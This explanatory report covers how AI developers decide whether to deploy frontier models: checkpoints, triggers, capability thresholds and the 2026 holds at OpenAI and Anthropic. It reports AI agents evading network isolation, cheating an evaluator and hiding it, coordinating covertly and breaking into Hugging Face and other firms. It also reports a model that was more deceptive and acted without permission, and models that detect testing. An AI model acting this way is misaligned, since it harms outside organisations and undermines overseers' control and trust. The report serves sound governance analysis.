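# Deciding Whether an Advanced AI System Is Safe to Deploy: Review Gates, Ethics Boards and Staged Release

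## What a deployment checkpoint is and where the idea comes from

A deployment checkpoint is a point where work on an AI system may not continue until a named person or body has reviewed the evidence and decided whether it is safe to go on. This go/no-go decision can be to proceed, to proceed with conditions, or to hold.

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model.

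A working checkpoint has five parts, and the Astra case shows most of them. The *trigger* is the event that forces a review, here a planned public release. The *standard* is what the system has to meet. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). The *evidence* came from alignment tests, which measure whether a system follows what people intend. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The *consequence* was that the release did not happen. The *decider* is the person or body with the authority to choose. Jain explained the decision, but CNA does not report who made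 it.

If a checkpoint lacks any one of the five, people may still meet and write reports, but nothing they do can change what happens to the system.

If no event is set to trigger a review, it happens when somebody finds the time. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed that AI agents in its test environments were sending traffic they were not permitted to send. The company understood what this meant only after an audit in July. Between those months, the agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that companies should record the time between a warning sign and its proper assessment. A rule to halt a test run when unexplained traffic appears might have led to an earlier audit.

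The harm from a missing standard is harder to notice, because a team that sees the results first can nearly always define "acceptable" to fit them. Medical journals faced the same problem in drug research, and since 2004 they have asked researchers to register a trial before it starts. Evidence matters for a similar reason. If no possible test result would have counted against the system, reviewers can rely only on the developer's confidence.

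If a committee can only advise, the choice stays with whoever wanted the release. And if a review has no consequence, it changes nothing, even when the right people do it well. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and would rather a company admit that it has not yet stopped anything. They draw on a finding from organisational sociology that institutions often adopt a procedure to look legitimate, then carry on as before. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject, but the sociological finding is much older than AI.

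### What the reviews cover

Most of these checkpoints apply to *frontier models*. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Under this definition, a model stops being frontier AI when better ones arrive, even though it is no less dangerous than before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) leaves out the comparison and includes any general-purpose system that can perform a wide range of tasks.

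The term *transformative AI* refers to a system's effect on society, regardless of how it ranks against its rivals. The usual definition, which Holden Karnofsky gave in 2016 while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. No laboratory test can establish in advance whether a system will do this, so the concept is more useful for explaining why people want checkpoints than as a criterion within one.

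*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. It counts designing, training and fine-tuning a system, and adding safeguards to it, as development. *External deployment* gives customers or the public access to a model. *Internal deployment* is a developer's own use of its model, including for AI research, before or without any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different protections for each stage: closed test environments during research, alignment testing and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against misuse and misbehaviour at scale once outsiders have access.

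An AI system can be unsafe even when only its developer uses it. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have discussed keeping their most capable systems in-house, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), which relays reporting by the American outlet Axios. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that restricting a model to the company does not guarantee safety.

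Two kinds of document record how a company runs its checkpoints. The first is a *safety framework*, which applies to every model and sets out which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of ability. The second is a *system card*, which comes later and reports one model's tests, limits and safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers adopt system cards unevenly and that most organisations do not work systematically through the ways people might misuse a system.

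In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the twelve safety frameworks that existed at the time. The elements it identified roughly match the five parts of a checkpoint.

| Part of a checkpoint | Nearest element in METR's comparison | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
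| Standard | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Evidence | Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |
| Decider | Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Consequence | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |

Only seven frameworks have all five: those of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon's no longer qualifies if the consequence must also include halting development. The perfect score for accountability overstates the companies' commitments, because METR counts an intention to set up oversight, which is weaker than naming a person who can stop a release. METR also compared what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and Anthropic has since replaced the version METR read.

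### Two families of danger

In *misuse*, a person uses a working system to cause harm, such as by building a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. In *unauthorised action*, the system does something that nobody with authority asked it to do. The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, calls these "malicious use" and "loss of control". Another common concern is AI that automates AI research, which would make both dangers grow faster. Google DeepMind sets separate thresholds for automated AI research.

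The families need different safeguards. Filtering dangerous requests and limiting who has access reduce misuse, but they do little to stop a model from overstepping its instructions while doing legitimate work for an honest user, which was the problem with Astra.

Misuse and unauthorised action also differ in when the danger begins. Misuse needs a user, so it grows with access, but unauthorised action can start in the laboratory, as it did repeatedly in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported in July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfigured test left it with internet access. In September Google said that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test of its hacking ability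 in May, in one case by guessing passwords. No customer was involved in these break-ins, so a checkpoint only at public release would not have prevented them.

### The borrowed models of review

AI companies borrowed the elements of this kind of review from older fields, each of which could rely on conditions that may not hold for AI.

The basic structure of a deployment checkpoint comes from product management. In the stage-gate process, which the management scholar Robert Cooper popularised in the 1980s, a company divides development into stages and places a gate before each one. At the gate, managers compare the team's work with criteria they set earlier, then fund the next stage, send the work back or end the project. An AI model may be less suited to this process because it could cause harm before it is finished. The UK government warned in 2023 that this could happen if somebody leaked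 or stole the model, or through the developer's own use. Ordinary product gates also rely heavily on commercial criteria, so a company that copies them unchanged will mostly be assessing whether its model will sell.

The idea of widening exposure in steps comes from clinical trials. A phase 1 trial gives a drug to a few dozen people to study its safety and dose. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in a larger group, and phase 3 compares the drug with existing treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of patients. Regulators then decide whether to approve the drug, and monitoring continues afterwards. This approach depends on the drug staying the same between phases and on side effects falling on the people who take it. But AI developers keep changing a model's training, tools and safeguards, and one malicious tester among a thousand could use the system to injure people who never touched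 it. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and may behave differently as a result.

Research ethics committees bring outside judgement to a study before it begins. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 made voluntary consent the first condition of experiments on human beings, and since 1974 American law has required review boards at institutions that receive federal health funding for such research. These committees protect identifiable participants, who can hear the risks, refuse to take part and later withdraw. Many of the people an AI system affects have no such chance. Job applicants may not know that a model was used to assess their application, and victims of AI-assisted cyber-attacks were never participants. A company can also dissolve a committee that no law requires, as Google did with its external AI ethics council in 2019, days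 after announcing it.

The phrase "go/no-go" is familiar from spaceflight. Before lift-off, the flight director polls the controller at each station, and any one of them can hold the launch by answering "no-go", without first persuading the others. Gene Kranz, a flight director during the Apollo years, described the practice in his memoir *Failure Is Not an Option* (2000). The poll is informative because controllers watch different instruments and judge them against limits agreed before the mission. In an AI company, reviewers may all rely on the same test report, in which case ten votes to proceed provide little more information than one.

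A launch is also a single moment, whereas a model's release follows potentially hundreds of decisions, by Rosenbacke and colleagues' estimate, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Those choices may have settled the answer before the poll. The consequences of delay differ too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called six weeks a substantial postponement in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart.

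Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty such precedents, from quarantine to the bank stress test, but say the list is illustrative and does not show that any of them will work for AI. That caution seems right. The precedents were slower, mostly stayed within one country's borders, and never had to deal with a system able to read the check and plan around it. They are useful for working out what a checkpoint needs, but are poor evidence that a particular one will work.

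### From GPT-2 to the holds of 2026

The history in AI itself is short. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, because it feared misuse. The first company safety framework followed in September 2023, built on a concept that METR had introduced that year, and in May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. A 2025 California law then required large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and the European Union added a code of practice under its AI Act. By 2026 companies were holding back their own work. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model got past its network isolation, unwire.hk reports, and it dropped Astra in the same period. On 30 November Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November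 to January and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new advanced models.

The Seoul commitments turned a practice of a few companies into a shared but voluntary promise. Signatories agreed to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment, and to set thresholds above which they would consider the risk intolerable. They also agreed to explain how they would respond as a model approached those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later, but by December 2025 METR counted only twelve published frameworks for twenty signatories. The more serious weakness is that the commitments let each company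 set its own thresholds and choose its own decision-maker, and give no outside body the power to penalise a breach.

The important difference between the later holds and the Seoul model is that the later holds are triggered earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed Astra's cancellation, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Anthropic's postponement came earlier still, before the model's main training had begun, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. He wrote that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address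 security* (2026). His statement specifies who would decide and when, with the company's own satisfaction as the standard.

### Why "safe" and "human-centred" are separate tests

The UK government defines safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. A system is *human-centred* if it serves purposes that the people it affects would accept, and lets them understand, contest or refuse its part in decisions about them. A system can meet either standard and fail the other, though reviewers often treat the two as one.

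An AI system can meet some safety requirements and still cause harm in other ways. A program that scores applications for housing benefit may have no information about pathogens and stay within its permissions, yet reject people for reasons that neither they nor the clerk can discover. A laboratory assistant that biologists helped to design, and that explains its reasoning and defers to its users, might still give a novice the missing step towards a dangerous virus.

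On a broad reading of safety, an unfair refusal is a safety matter because it is a harm, and the frameworks of Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination among their risks. But most of the frameworks in METR's comparison concentrate on severe dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, and a model can clear every threshold for those dangers while treating people badly.

The word "humanist" can blur the difference between keeping an AI system under control and making it fair to people. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models titled "Humanist AI in practice". Rosenbacke and colleagues list four constraints from it, all about control: a model must not resist correction or shutdown, widen its own scope, adopt goals nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. The benefits program could satisfy all four without becoming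 any fairer to the applicant.

The evidence also differs. Specialists can test in a laboratory whether a model helps with a cyber-attack, but finding out whether it serves applicants well requires asking the applicants, who may disagree about what the system is for. If a checkpoint merges the two results into one score, a product's popularity can offset its danger, so a reviewer who cares about both needs to record separate verdicts.

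## Deciding when to hold a review and how long it lasts

A developer can place a gate at five points in a model's life: before training, during training, before internal deployment, before release, and after a material change to a model already in use. An early gate can prevent more harm, but reviewers know less about the model at that point.

Before training there is no model to test, so reviewers rely on the training plan, the results for the previous model and the state of the company's security. They can ask whether the computers that will hold the new model are safe from theft, and whether the team has fixed the faults it found last time. Stopping is also cheapest at this stage, because the company has not yet spent the training budget.

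Developers can test intermediate versions of a model during training. Training usually begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes later and often lets the model act in practice environments, with tools and sometimes a network connection. Because a model can do damage at that stage, developers have good reason to hold a review before it starts.

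A gate before internal deployment matters because employees often give a model access to things no customer can reach, such as the company's own code. They may also use the model to build its successor. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and did not release them, yet staff were already using unreleased models in their research. If the company had reviewed models only at release, nobody would have had to approve that use.

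Reviewers have the most evidence just before release, since the model is finished and testers have had time with it. They also face the most pressure then, because the company has already spent the money on development and may have promised customers a release date.

The last position, after a material change, exists because a model's abilities depend partly on the other software, tools and extra computing power that developers combine with it while it runs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a system's risks increasingly come from these additions. A model that could only write text when it passed its review might later get a web browser, a company's passwords and permission to work overnight. Its parameters would be the same, but the review would no longer describe the system people were using.

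### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during testing, before a release review could have prevented it. OpenAI was putting AI *agents*, models that carry out long tasks using tools, through training exercises and tests of their hacking ability. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly found that agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

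OpenAI's technical report of the same month dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, about two months after OpenAI's engineers had first seen unauthorised traffic. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that agents in its own tests were probably responsible.

OpenAI once rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. A pause like this is of little use unless someone has to show that the cause is gone before work can resume.

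The longer pauses came later. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, which had found break-ins by its own models, said on 31 August that it had halted cyber tests with outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's late-September suspension followed a separate incident and went further.

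In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, might take over computers across the internet. That is one executive's forecast, but whether or not it proves right, a developer needs a review gate before it gives a model tools and network access, even in a test.

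### What sets off a review

Laws and company frameworks use four triggers for a review: the computing power used in training, measured capability, elapsed time, and incidents.

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. California's 2025 law uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶. The first versions of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks used growth instead of a fixed amount. They called for new tests after a twofold, fourfold and sixfold increase respectively in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. All three companies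 have since rewritten those frameworks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such fixed criteria soon go out of date, and that a regulator with the power to update them may still struggle to do it well. Compute triggers also miss most changes made after training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, and giving a model a browser uses no training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the large companies that build frontier models, regardless of how much compute any one model uses. Their proposal determines which companies are subject to the rules, but each company still has to decide when to hold a review.

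Measured capability is closer to what people are worried about. The version of Anthropic's safety framework that took effect in July 2026 includes an unusual trigger of this type, based on the speed of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. The difficulty with capability triggers is that they require testing, and the developer and outside reviewers may interpret the results differently.

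Developers can hold reviews at fixed intervals, so nobody has to judge whether one is due. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Regular reviews catch slow changes that no single event would reveal, but their timing doesn't depend on how much has happened since the last review.

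Incidents reveal problems that no test predicted. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines do not require anyone to stop work. A review triggered by an incident also cannot start until someone recognises the incident, which OpenAI did not do until July.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
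|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ calculations (EU); 10²⁶ (California) | Misses new tools and better methods |
| Measured capability | Progress at twice the earlier fastest rate (Anthropic) | Open to dispute |
| Elapsed time | Six months (EU code); three months for internal use (California) | Ignores the pace of change |
| Incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk (California) | Comes after the event |

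Because the weaknesses differ, a developer would do best to use all four and hold a review when the first one is met.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In November 2026 Anthropic announced two measures that directly affect the timing of its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented them as first steps towards a law he would like to see.

Anthropic delayed its next model, which put back pretraining by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that they had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The number is hard to judge without knowing how serious the issues were. Some press reports confused this delay with a separate measure, Anthropic's hold on general releases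 of new frontier models. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* distinguishes the two and also reports that the company postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

The other new measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. This is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own.

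Much work falls outside the rule. Researchers can keep using older models, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay on a software blog, notes that alignment, security and safety research are exempt. Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. The essay adds that outsiders cannot check either measure, because they never saw the original training date and will not see which jobs use a new model in its first fortnight. The essay also points out that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing, includes the delay among the risks to investors. The blogger takes this as a sign that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

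Because Anthropic trains models so quickly, waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model in capability research would restrain the development cycle far more than waiting 14 days, and would also burden the company far more. If Anthropic finishes a new frontier model every month or two, as it did between July and October, a 14-day wait covers a quarter to a half of the time in which that model is the newest. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, Anthropic would often finish the next model before it could use the last one in this research.

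### How far models move between reviews

Researchers often track AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic said in June 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months in a March 2025 measurement, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(t/4) in *t* months.

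| Period | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if length doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 times | 1.05 times |
| Six weeks | 1.27 times | 1.15 times |
| 60 days | 1.41 times | 1.22 times |
| 90 days | 1.67 times | 1.34 times |
| Six months | 2.83 times | 1.81 times |

Suppose the best model can do tasks that take a person 12 hours, the figure Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 4.6. The best model would manage tasks of 13 hours after 14 days and about 34 hours after six months. A company that reviews its models every six months would therefore be relying on evidence about much weaker systems just before each review. To keep task length from growing 1.5 times between reviews, it would have to review its models about every ten weeks.

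Outside reviews add a further lag. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's position as of 15 July and came out on 5 November. On the four-month doubling trend, task length would have grown by a factor of 1.9 between those dates.

The calculation shows how quickly a review's findings go out of date, but not how long a review should take, which depends on the work reviewers have to do. The 1.08 figure does not measure the effect of Anthropic's 14-day wait, because other research continues during the wait. Task length is also a poor guide to danger. A model close to a dangerous threshold might cross it with 8 per cent growth, while another might nearly triple its task length without getting any better at, for example, designing a pathogen.

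The measure is also uncertain. It usually gives the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, and that length is much shorter if people need more reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts the model's limit at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50 per cent success rate, but 27 minutes for 80 per cent. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip explained in May 2026 that the newest results are the least certain, because long tasks are expensive to build and METR's collection has few of them.

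### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

Better evidence on the pace of development comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR's staff studied from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

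The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models that Anthropic had not released raised this estimate. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in its report on its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

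METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though Infobae notes that this figure is very uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a long commentary on the study, thezvi reports that METR saw data on training methods, computing power and staffing, and conducted about 15 interviews. Employees said that AI mostly assists them and seldom makes advances on its own. In informal polls they put their own productivity gain at about 12 times, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because they took little effort to give and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

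The estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may be where AI improves fastest. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated models' practical effects. METR's team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

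The larger problem is that readers cannot check most of METR's assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and credit for using them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The finding of rapid acceleration is more credible, however, because it was awkward for Anthropic, which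 was calling for a slowdown.

If METR is right, a rule that required a review after every fourfold increase in raw training compute would not have produced reviews more often, even though capabilities were improving twice as fast. Anthropic's trigger based on the speed of progress should have caught the change, but people disagree about whether it has. The company wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has. In its review of the August risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed an early-warning threshold. When a trigger is a ratio between two uncertain rates, a company can spend months in dispute over whether it has to act.

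### Slower development or faster reviews

If models change faster than people can review them, a company can slow the development or speed up the reviews.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to study the danger. Current models can, so he thinks an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. METR's study gives some support to the idea that more time improves a review. METR's understanding of what might limit further progress changed several times as more data arrived, so a shorter study might well have reached a different answer. The study took eleven weeks, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not one of 60 or 14 days.

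One objection is that the measures so far, such as a six-week delay, are too small given the argument for them. A late start may not even produce a weaker model, because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and apply them when training begins. The extra time also helps only if somebody uses it for checking. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) criticises Amodei for rejecting a full pause without explaining why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would recognise that it could not. On the other hand, a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to its rivals. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind American ones.

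The case for faster reviews starts from the concern, raised by Karnofsky (2024) in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, that research on AI risk could take decades to mature. He proposed that companies adopt rough safety practices early, find their faults in use and revise the practices often, much as they develop their products. On this approach, critics should pay less attention to how rigorous a framework is and more to how often the company updates it and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, which has followed this approach by repeatedly revising its framework.

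Quick, rough reviews can reach a reassuring answer on thin evidence. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument drew on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In August, the next report still understated the acceleration under way, in METR's judgement. Karnofsky might reply that outsiders found both faults because the company had published early, but Anthropic went on building models during the three months or so that each correction took to appear.

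AI could speed up parts of a review, such as running tests and searching records for signs of misbehaviour. But the parts that aren't sped up limit how much time this can save, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If people spend three weeks of an eleven-week review interviewing staff and arguing over what the results mean, the review will still take at least three weeks even if everything else is automated. Reviewers could automate the interviews and discussions too, but they would then be relying on AI to judge AI, and might be using the same model they were meant to assess.

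It therefore makes sense to automate the routine tests first, then pace development to match the time the remaining human work takes. Few outsiders know how long that work takes. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Publishing these times would not oblige anyone to slow down, and a company could make its checking time look better by checking less. But if the building time kept falling while the checking time stayed the same, outsiders would at least have a warning that reviews were falling behind.

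## Setting the standard a model must meet

Developers can base a safety standard on a model's abilities or on the harm it might cause. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. One example is being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills thousands of people.

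A review exists to control risk, which depends only partly on what the model can do. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how skilled they are, how well the safeguards work and how quickly others could respond. A model that fifty vetted researchers use behind a filter poses less risk than the same model available for anyone to download.

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers nevertheless mostly use capability thresholds, probably because a company can test a model's abilities before release but cannot count the people who would use the model to attack somebody.

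A company can use a capability threshold to decide that it needs a misuse filter, but not to decide whether a filter that stops 90 per cent of dangerous requests is good enough. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safeguards are harder to justify and adjust when companies do not tie them to specific accident scenarios. Capability tests also miss some harms altogether, such as violations of fundamental rights. They would not have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because of how it behaved.

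### The levels that developers use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers.

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
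| Cyber-attacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery of useful security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a single broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

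A model rated High needs protection against theft while OpenAI develops it. If it is rated High for weapons or cyber-attacks, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model rated High for cyber-attacks also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. All these measures are meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

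GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model, was the first model to reach the Critical level for cyber-attacks, and the first to reach Critical at all. OpenAI announced this on 1 September 2026 and released the model two days later, but allowed only a group of testers to use its most advanced hacking abilities. The 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. In mid-August the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

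OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards the company wanted for GPT-6 Astra. They had to stop attackers from using the model and catch the model if it acted without permission. In tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

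These are large improvements, and other filters and monitors back up the refusals. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it did not say how much remaining risk would have been too much, so outsiders cannot tell whether, say, 80 per cent would also have been sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, had already objected that the framework was not much of a commitment because it included so little about how sure the company had to be.

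Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 applies to a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 applies to a model that can help expert teams create new weapons that could cause far more destruction than past catastrophes. For CB-1, Anthropic uses access controls, security against theft, and filters that block dangerous requests as they arrive.

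The consequences of CB-2 are less definite. Anthropic built its original 2023 policy on if-then commitments, under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from its own plans. It relies heavily on risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the danger and explains why it thinks its safeguards are adequate.

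*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both judgements can be right, since the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

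OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is much harder to reach. Measured by pace, it requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. METR estimates an acceleration of about two times for Anthropic, which would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the level for weapons if it gives people with low or moderate resources enough help to cause severe additional expected harm. Google DeepMind sets its tests to raise an alert before a model reaches a level. The company must review a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a level. For the levels on automated AI research, it must also do this before large-scale internal use.

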